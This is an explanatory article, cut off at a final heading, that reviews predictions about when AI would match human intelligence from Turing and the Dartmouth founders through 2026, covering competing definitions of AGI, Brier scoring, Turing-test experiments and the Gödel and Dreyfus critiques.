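# Can AI close the gap with human intelligence? The record of predictions from 1950 to 2026

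## What the question asks and how a prediction is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, playing chess or proving a theorem. Since 1950, researchers have predicted when such machines would match people, and critics have replied that they never would, or at least not with the methods of the day. The gap they are arguing about is the difference between what the best AI systems and people can do on stated tasks under stated conditions. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed to compare the predictions with events. Early forecasts were mostly far too optimistic, while many of those made since 2021 about language, mathematics and programming were too cautious.

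### Possibility, method and date

The question of whether AI can close the gap can mean three things: whether any machine could match human intelligence, whether current methods could do so with more money and refinement, or whether it will happen by a given date. Writers on both sides often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". No such machine existed in 1985, but this shows only that Simon had the date wrong. A long run of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust people who name dates, but concluding that such a machine is impossible requires a separate argument. A single machine that matched people would be enough to prove that it is possible.

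A critic can also be right about the method and wrong about the date, if the present approach stalls and another succeeds soon afterwards. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, attribute much, but far from all, of the dispute about dates to differing definitions. Specialists with the same training and data still reach very different conclusions about whether current approaches can succeed at all, and when.

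### The methods

In this debate, a method is the basic way engineers build the leading AI systems of a period. In symbolic AI, people write explicit symbols and rules, and the machine applies them. A symbolic program for diagnosing car engines might hold thousands of rules such as "if the starter turns but the engine does not fire, check the fuel", and it can't diagnose problems its rules don't cover.

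A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired output for each example and adjusts the connection strengths, called parameters, to reduce the error. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units on large amounts of data.

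A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Predicting words well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded outcome, such as a won game or a correct answer. Developers now apply this method to language models as well.

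Scaling means improving a system with more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the same basic method. A paradigm shift happens when most of the field replaces one basic method with another. The border between the two is blurry. After heavy reinforcement learning, and inside a harness (software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated attempts), a language model is very different from a bare text predictor. Anyone who predicts that language models will never do some task should say beforehand whether the prediction includes models trained and equipped this way.

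### The target

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave out jobs where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. This standard is very demanding, because HLMI has not been reached if machines fall short on even one task, or if they can do the work but cost ten times a human worker's wage.

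Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had used the same name for a much easier standard, a machine that could do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". One of the experts they surveyed could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they perhaps should have specified "most", which could mean most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. A third definition, in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, is AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out jobs such as bricklaying and nursing. A forecaster could give a different date for each definition without contradiction.

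Changing even one word of a question can change the forecast. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2116, against 2047 for every *task*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or they may have forecast when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be able to do the work.

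Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined even more loosely. It means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, without specifying which people or which tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, compares the best-known definitions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton defines it as AI that is at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A team at Google DeepMind grades AI against skilled people. A system that matches the median skilled person is "competent" AGI, and one at the 90th percentile is "expert" AGI. Todd thinks skilled people are the right comparison because employers don't hire people at random.

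Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a "well-educated adult" instead, and tried to make the comparison measurable. They took a standard psychological theory of human abilities, adapted the tests psychologists use on people, and combined the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The single score combines very uneven results, which are near the human level in reading, writing and mathematics and far below it in memory.

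All of these definitions concern what a machine can do. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. For example, an engineer can work out how to solve one type of IQ test question and write the solution into a program, which then answers correctly because of the engineer's intelligence. Training a system on an enormous number of examples can have the same effect without a hand-written solution. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account how much a system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones. If two systems end up equally good at an unfamiliar game, the one that began with less relevant knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.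 ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests on this idea, states the goal in its *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

The two approaches can give opposite results for the same system. One system might do most paid work after vast training but still learn new things far more slowly than a child, while another might learn as fast as any person but be useless on its first day in every job. Simon's "any work a man can do" is a broad performance standard because it includes manual work, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

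Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the psychological test battery and Chollet's learning standard, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the details deserve some caution, but another judge seems unlikely to find that all these definitions agree.

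Some researchers would drop the word "general". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, say that people are specialists in what evolution required of them. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has answered that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. The dispute matters little for judging forecasts, since the forecasters were talking about AI matching people, however general people may be.

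### Moving the goalposts, and declaring victory early

Observers of AI have long noticed that an ability tends to stop counting as intelligence once machines have it, a pattern called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each new success, at draughts or at simple reasoning problems, by saying "that's not thinking".

Chollet thinks the critics were often right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, which observers can fairly infer from the play. A chess program can reach the same strength through shortcuts that are useless for anything else. On this view, people who came to see chess as weaker evidence of intelligence were correcting a bad inference. That seems a sound reason to change one's mind about what chess shows, but a critic who predicted that no machine would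 ever beat the world champion was still wrong once a machine did, whatever anyone later decided about the intelligence involved. The fair rule is to judge each forecast by the words its author used at the time, including forecasts by optimists who later say that "human level" only ever meant something modest.

The opposite error is to treat success at one task as proof of general ability. Many researchers in the 1970s expected a program to need planning, learning and judgement to play top-level chess, because people do. In Chollet's words, "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". A recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.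 Yet ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Language may be an exception. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of requests, so "we got AGI when we started to have language". People with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation inside language models. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. This is again the dispute over whether to judge intelligence by performance or by learning, and listing what models can do will not settle it.

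### What makes a prediction checkable

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Without these, nobody can prove either claim right or wrong.

A checkable prediction needs a date, a probability, and a target that a stranger could verify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* contains a good example. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured on a named benchmark. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate probability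 forecasts on world events) put the same chance at 2028, and the median member of the public put it at 2037.

Websites that collect forecasts of AGI have to replace the idea with criteria that a referee can apply. Sarma and colleagues warn that these criteria are usually narrower than the idea and therefore easier to meet, which probably makes the predicted dates earlier. A forecast must also say what is supposed to happen on the date. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both turn out right, because a capable system could exist for years before it has a major effect on jobs.

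Sceptical predictions need the same treatment. "No machine will do this before 2035" is as easy to check as any optimist's forecast. One success would refute "No machine will ever do this", but no amount of waiting could confirm it. A statement that machines do not *really* understand what they write, with no test attached, is not a prediction in this sense.

### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

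A group's median forecast is the middle answer, with half the forecasters expecting the event earlier and half later. A single forecaster's median date is the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Published figures combine individual forecasts in different ways. The AI Futures Project takes the median of its participants' median dates. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves and took the year at which the average reached 50%. A forecast of 50% by 2047 will not be refuted if HLMI has not arrived by the end of that year, because it implies the same odds of a later arrival.

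One way to judge probability forecasts is by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happen, and likewise at every other probability. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. No AGI forecasts have known outcomes yet, so forecasters can offer at most a good record on shorter-term questions.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one person gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 60%, and it happened, the first person's score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second's is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

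| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline to beat. Because errors are squared, confident mistakes add far more to the score than hesitant ones. If the real chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score will be (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best on average by giving their honest estimate, without exaggerating or hedging. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten, so comparisons between forecasters should use averages over the same set of questions.

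Most older predictions about AI did not include a probability. Simon wrote that machines "will be capable", which a reader would score 1, the worst possible score, if they took it as certainty, or 0.64 if they took it as 80% confidence. Neither score means much, so a reader can only compare the stated target and date of such a forecast with what happened.

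## What the founders of AI predicted, 1950 to 1972

### Turing's fifty years

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest of the famous dated predictions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, each trying to seem human, and then says which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes. This was a forecast for around 2000, not the standard for passing, as *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the game, also notes. To pass, the machine must fool interrogators as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman.

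Turing reasoned mostly about storage and labour. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The computer he used in Manchester held about 165,000. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could write a billion in fifty years if none of it had to be discarded. He hoped to speed this up by programming a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

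No program had met the forecast by 2000. Language models brought the first controlled results near Turing's figure. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that people in a public online test took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported that in a randomised five-minute version, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. Each interrogator in these tests talked to only one partner, which is easier for the machine than Turing's game, where the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

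Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, then ran the full game. In 1,023 games, 126 students and 158 paid online workers chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes per game. Some models received only background information and brief instructions to seem human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Turing's 70% means the interrogator picks the machine as the human at least 30% of the time.

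| Machine | Picked as the human by students | Picked as the human by online workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, both models easily beat Turing's figure of 30%, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person. In another 396 fifteen-minute games, they picked GPT-5 59% of the time. GPT-4.5 came out in 2025, so Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. But 30% is a low threshold, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the online workers. Some of them chose ELIZA because they thought it was too rude to be an AI, a reason people could hardly have given in 2000.

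Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish, with no time limit and games of 30 to 100 minutes. They preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because it had presumably been trained on far less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Many judges wrongly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be as high as about two thirds, which is still within Turing's 70% limit.

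Turing also made a much more cautious forecast, which most accounts leave out. He said on BBC radio in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Interrogators in the recent tests could ask whatever they liked, so machines met that standard about 25 years early. However, the interrogators were lay people, and Jones and Bergen leave open whether experts, or interrogators given hours to talk, would identify the machines.

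Language models learn from text and from rewarded attempts, which is closer to Turing's child machine than to his sixty programmers. At 16 binary digits each, Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 trillion digits, roughly 6,500 times the storage Turing estimated, though a smaller model might also have been enough.

### The Dartmouth summer and the first programs

Turing thought the main problem was programming, and the people who gave AI its name agreed. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten men to study how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. They wrote that existing computers might be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs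 taking full advantage of what we have".

McCarthy and colleagues hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, although people sometimes describe their proposal as a plan to solve AI in one summer. The hoped-for advance was too vague to grade, but McCarthy was still disappointed. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes him saying fifty years later that "AI is harder than we thought".

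*AI prediction case study 1*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, argues that this confidence looked reasonable in 1955. The organisers had already turned hard problems into simple models and then into working machines. Computers already did mathematics that only highly trained people could do, so people had little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder. But the IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who thought such a machine could be intelligent had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

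The best evidence for optimism came from two programs by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. Both relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but don't guarantee success. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *The Research of Allen Newell* that Newell had encountered the idea as a student in the mathematician George Polya's classes.

Logic Theorist looked for proofs in elementary logic. Suppose it had to prove that if a statement *p* implies its own falsehood, then *p* is false, or in symbols (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*. It could use the axiom (*p* ∨ *p*) → *p*, meaning "if *p* or *p*, then *p*", and the definition of *A* → *B* as ¬*A* ∨ *B*. The proof takes two steps:

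1. Put ¬*p* in place of *p* throughout the axiom, which gives (¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) → ¬*p*.
2. By the definition, ¬*p* ∨ ¬*p* is the same as *p* → ¬*p*. Rewriting it gives (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*, as required.

When no axiom fitted, the program worked backwards. To prove *B*, it looked for a known theorem of the form *A* → *B* and made *A* its new goal. Each goal could lead to several others, forming a tree, and the program used heuristics to choose the branches that looked most promising, a method called heuristic search.

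The General Problem Solver separated the search procedure from the subject matter, so the same procedure could work on different puzzles. Its main technique, means-ends analysis, was to find the most important difference between the present situation and the goal, then choose an action to reduce it. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. For example, a puzzle might have three pegs and two discs, with the small disc on top of the large one on the left peg. The task is to move both to the right peg, one at a time, without ever putting the large disc on the small one. The main difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. The small disc blocks it, so the program first moves the small disc to the middle peg. It then moves the large disc to the right peg and puts the small one on top.

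### Simon and Newell's ten years

In November 1957, with Logic Theorist working, Simon addressed a conference of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published lecture, contains four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would accept computer-written music as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

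Simon admitted that there were still very few examples of successful heuristic programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage listing his evidence. One program told the letter O from the letter A, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several knew the rudiments of chess, and one designed small electric motors. From these he concluded that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans". The applied mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal. Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

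The chess prediction is the easiest of the four to grade. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as "important". It could be dated to 1996 on a lenient reading, when an automatic prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, or to 2026 on a strict one, when AI proved famous open problems 59 years after the deadline.

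Simon and Newell did not say which critics, or how many, had to approve of the music. Simon had already told his audience that a "competent judge" found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so on a generous reading the prediction had almost been met when he made it. The prediction about psychology followed from how the group saw its own programs. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory to predict how people handle particular tasks and to explain the processes they use, which a running program can do step by step. Programs influenced psychology, but in 1967 most psychologists still did not write their theories as programs.

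Simon never conceded that the predictions had failed. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is hard to accept given the 1957 wording, because none of the four clearly came true on time, and the two with the clearest outcomes were decades late.

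### Why success on small problems did not carry over

Researchers had chosen chess partly because they thought it would reveal general intelligence. Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949, that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking was possible or to narrow their idea of thinking. Many early researchers went further and expected the principles behind great chess to apply to everything else.

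The trouble was the size of the search. The puzzle with two discs has only nine possible arrangements, so almost any method will solve it. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a game might last 80 turns, 40 for each player, which gives about 35⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹²³, possible lines of play. Shannon's own estimate was 10¹²⁰, more than the number of atoms in the known universe, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Researchers call this growth in possibilities the combinatorial explosion.

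Faster computers help little in chess, because looking one move further ahead for each player multiplies the work by 35 × 35, or 1,225. Even a machine a thousand times faster can't quite do that in the same time. Heuristics help more, but a program that discarded all but five moves in every position would still have about 10⁵⁶ lines to search over a whole game. A practical program has to stop looking after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, which requires knowledge of chess. Newell, Simon and Shaw designed a program to play in this selective, human way, and it took more than an hour per move.

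Proofs have the same problem. If there are five plausible steps at each point, a program may have to search up to 125 sequences to find a three-step proof and up to 95 trillion to find a twenty-step proof. A program that easily finds short proofs may therefore be far from being able to find long ones.

Chess and logic have exact rules. To use the General Problem Solver, someone had to describe the possible situations, the actions and the differences that each action reduced. In the 1957 lecture, Simon's example of a harder kind of problem was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. Nobody can list the legal moves in that task or say exactly when it is finished. The lecture's promise to computerise such work depended on the missing descriptions being about as easy to write as those for a puzzle. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, found the AI laboratory growing explosively.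 A few years later, in his words, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

### Dates for general intelligence

Some of the founders also predicted when machines would match or surpass people overall. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, gave the most precise dates, which Muehlhauser collected. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. He reasoned that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more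 than that.

By 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. In 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine existed in 2004, and none exists in December 2026. Unlike most of his colleagues, Good gave ranges and a rough probability. Any probability above 50% for a machine by 2000 gives a Brier score worse than the 0.25 baseline.

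Simon's prediction about machines doing "any work a man can do" within twenty years is usually dated to 1965, but he first published it in 1960, so the deadline was 1980. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) explains that the essay containing the prediction was about how people and machines would divide a company's work. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He also did not fear mass unemployment. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) dismissed "the bogeyman of automation" as a distraction from real problems.

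Muehlhauser cites the passage on comparative advantage as a reason to doubt that Simon meant anything like human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The passage does change the picture of the economy Simon expected, but it weakens his technical claim less. Comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and nursing twice as fast, it is better used for accounts, and people do the nursing. Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be *technologically* capable of all human work by 1980.

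Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. None had when he died in 2016, but he had said only that they might, so the forecast can't be refuted. In 1967 he wrote, more boldly, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction had failed by 1997. Whether it would be true in 2026 depends on how many compartments count as "few".

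Minsky probably never made the most famous prediction attributed to him. Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and described the robot as ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

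Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that line before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his view as more cautious than it was. Still, the *Life* quotation is too unreliable to count against him, and the 1967 passage, which he wrote himself, is enough to show his optimism.

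| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Method that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing (1950): at most 70% correct identification after five minutes | About 2000 | Came true about 25 years late | Language models |
| Simon and Newell (1957): computer chess champion | 1967 | Came true 30 years late | Fast search on special hardware |
| Simon and Newell (1957): important new theorem | 1967 | Came true 29 or 59 years late | Automatic proof search, or language models |
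| Simon and Newell (1957): music that critics value | 1967 | Too vague to grade | |
| Simon and Newell (1957): psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Did not happen | |
| Simon (1960): any work a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened | |
| Good (1962): explosion of machine-made progress | 1978 | Did not happen | |
| Minsky (1967): few compartments of intellect left | About 1992 to 1997 | Did not happen by then | |
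| Good (1970): ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Did not happen | |

### What their colleagues expected

Some people who worked with computers were less optimistic. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He proposed that people and computers work together until then, and added that the wait might be "10 or 500" years.

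Shannon's forecasts have proved the most accurate. In the early 1960s he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different sort of computer, in which groups of components share a function and no single part has an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network. He expected nothing spectacular from imitating the brain's nerve cells for "the next decade or two", unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Shannon had helped to organise Dartmouth, and his forecasts show that good predictions were possible with the knowledge of the time. Muehlhauser thinks that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time, he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky.

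In the earliest known survey on the question, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence predicted when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's deadline was 2022, and GPT-4, released the following year, was still far below the level of an educated adult on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues. Only the largest group, the 42%, has not been proved wrong. The survey does not seem to have included a question about confidence, so the answers cannot be given a Brier score. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the subject until 2005.

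## Arguments that machines cannot close the gap, from 1961

Shannon and Pierce doubted the dates the founders had predicted. Other critics argued that computers would never match people. Such an argument may apply to every possible machine or only to one way of building them, and the critics did not always say which they meant.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply step by step. If such a system can express basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in it. Gödel constructed one, usually called G, which amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If G had a proof, the system could check it and prove that G has a proof, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore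 cannot prove G, so G is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned the theorem into an argument against thinking machines in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989:

1. A computer that produces mathematical statements by following a program is equivalent to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own G.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
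4. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine cannot. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is equal to a human mind.

If it worked, this argument would cover all computers, whatever their programs. The trouble is in the third step, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can usually prove that conditional statement itself. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. A mathematician may reasonably claim to know this about a small set of axioms, but Lucas needed it for a system that matches everything the mathematician can prove, which would be far too complicated for anyone to check. Nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent either. Even Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, published axioms for arithmetic that turned out to be inconsistent.

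The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence much like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

The librarian Mortimer Taube also used Gödel's theorem against AI in a 1961 book. Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so a machine might be too, and finds no answer to this in Taube. Penrose answered that the brain uses physical processes no computer can simulate, but there is little evidence that it does. The Gödel argument also has little to do with the gap as measured on tasks, since hardly any human work involves proving one's own Gödel statement.

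### Dreyfus on relevance and context

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, based his argument on what programs were failing to do. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. He saw a pattern of quick success on easy tasks followed by very little progress. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, but programs still could not use context to choose the right word. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen.

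Researchers had described each success as a step towards the goal. Dreyfus wrote that, by that standard, climbing a tree would count as "tangible progress toward flight to the moon".

His explanation began with a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through possible moves. Programs could do the second part, which Dreyfus called "counting out". But people consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by going through the possibilities one at a time. Dreyfus thought that the whole board, dimly perceived, had drawn the player's attention there. He generalised this into an argument about everyday life:

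1. A digital computer can use only definite facts and explicit rules.
2. In an everyday situation, no one can list all the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past results, but the race may turn on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.
3. A program that checks every such fact will never finish, and one that ignores most of them will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.
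4. A second program to pick out the relevant facts does not help, because it needs its own way of telling what is relevant.
5. People escape the problem because they sense what matters without listing the alternatives.

Interpreting language is also circular. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled. A program that must determine each word's meaning before moving on therefore cannot interpret even the first word.

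Dreyfus used this argument to sort tasks into four areas and forecast how far digital computers would get in each, so readers can check much of the paper even though it contains no dates.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast for digital computers | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rote association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Success | Success |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, draughts, easy logic | Success | Success |
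| Complex formal tasks | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Success only to a small extent | Computers beat the best players at chess and go, and have proved famous open problems |
| Non-formal tasks | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | Failure | Neural networks do all three on digital computers |

He did not rule out thinking machines. He accepted that the brain is a physical object and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it, but nobody knew the equations, and solving them would take far too long. Progress in the last two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". In the meantime he recommended that people work with computers, much as Licklider had. He thought a chess player who found the interesting part of the board and let a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent.

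His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) developed the argument. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises it as the claim that skilled performance depends on know-how that comes from having a body and being in a situation, and that rules cannot capture this know-how.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

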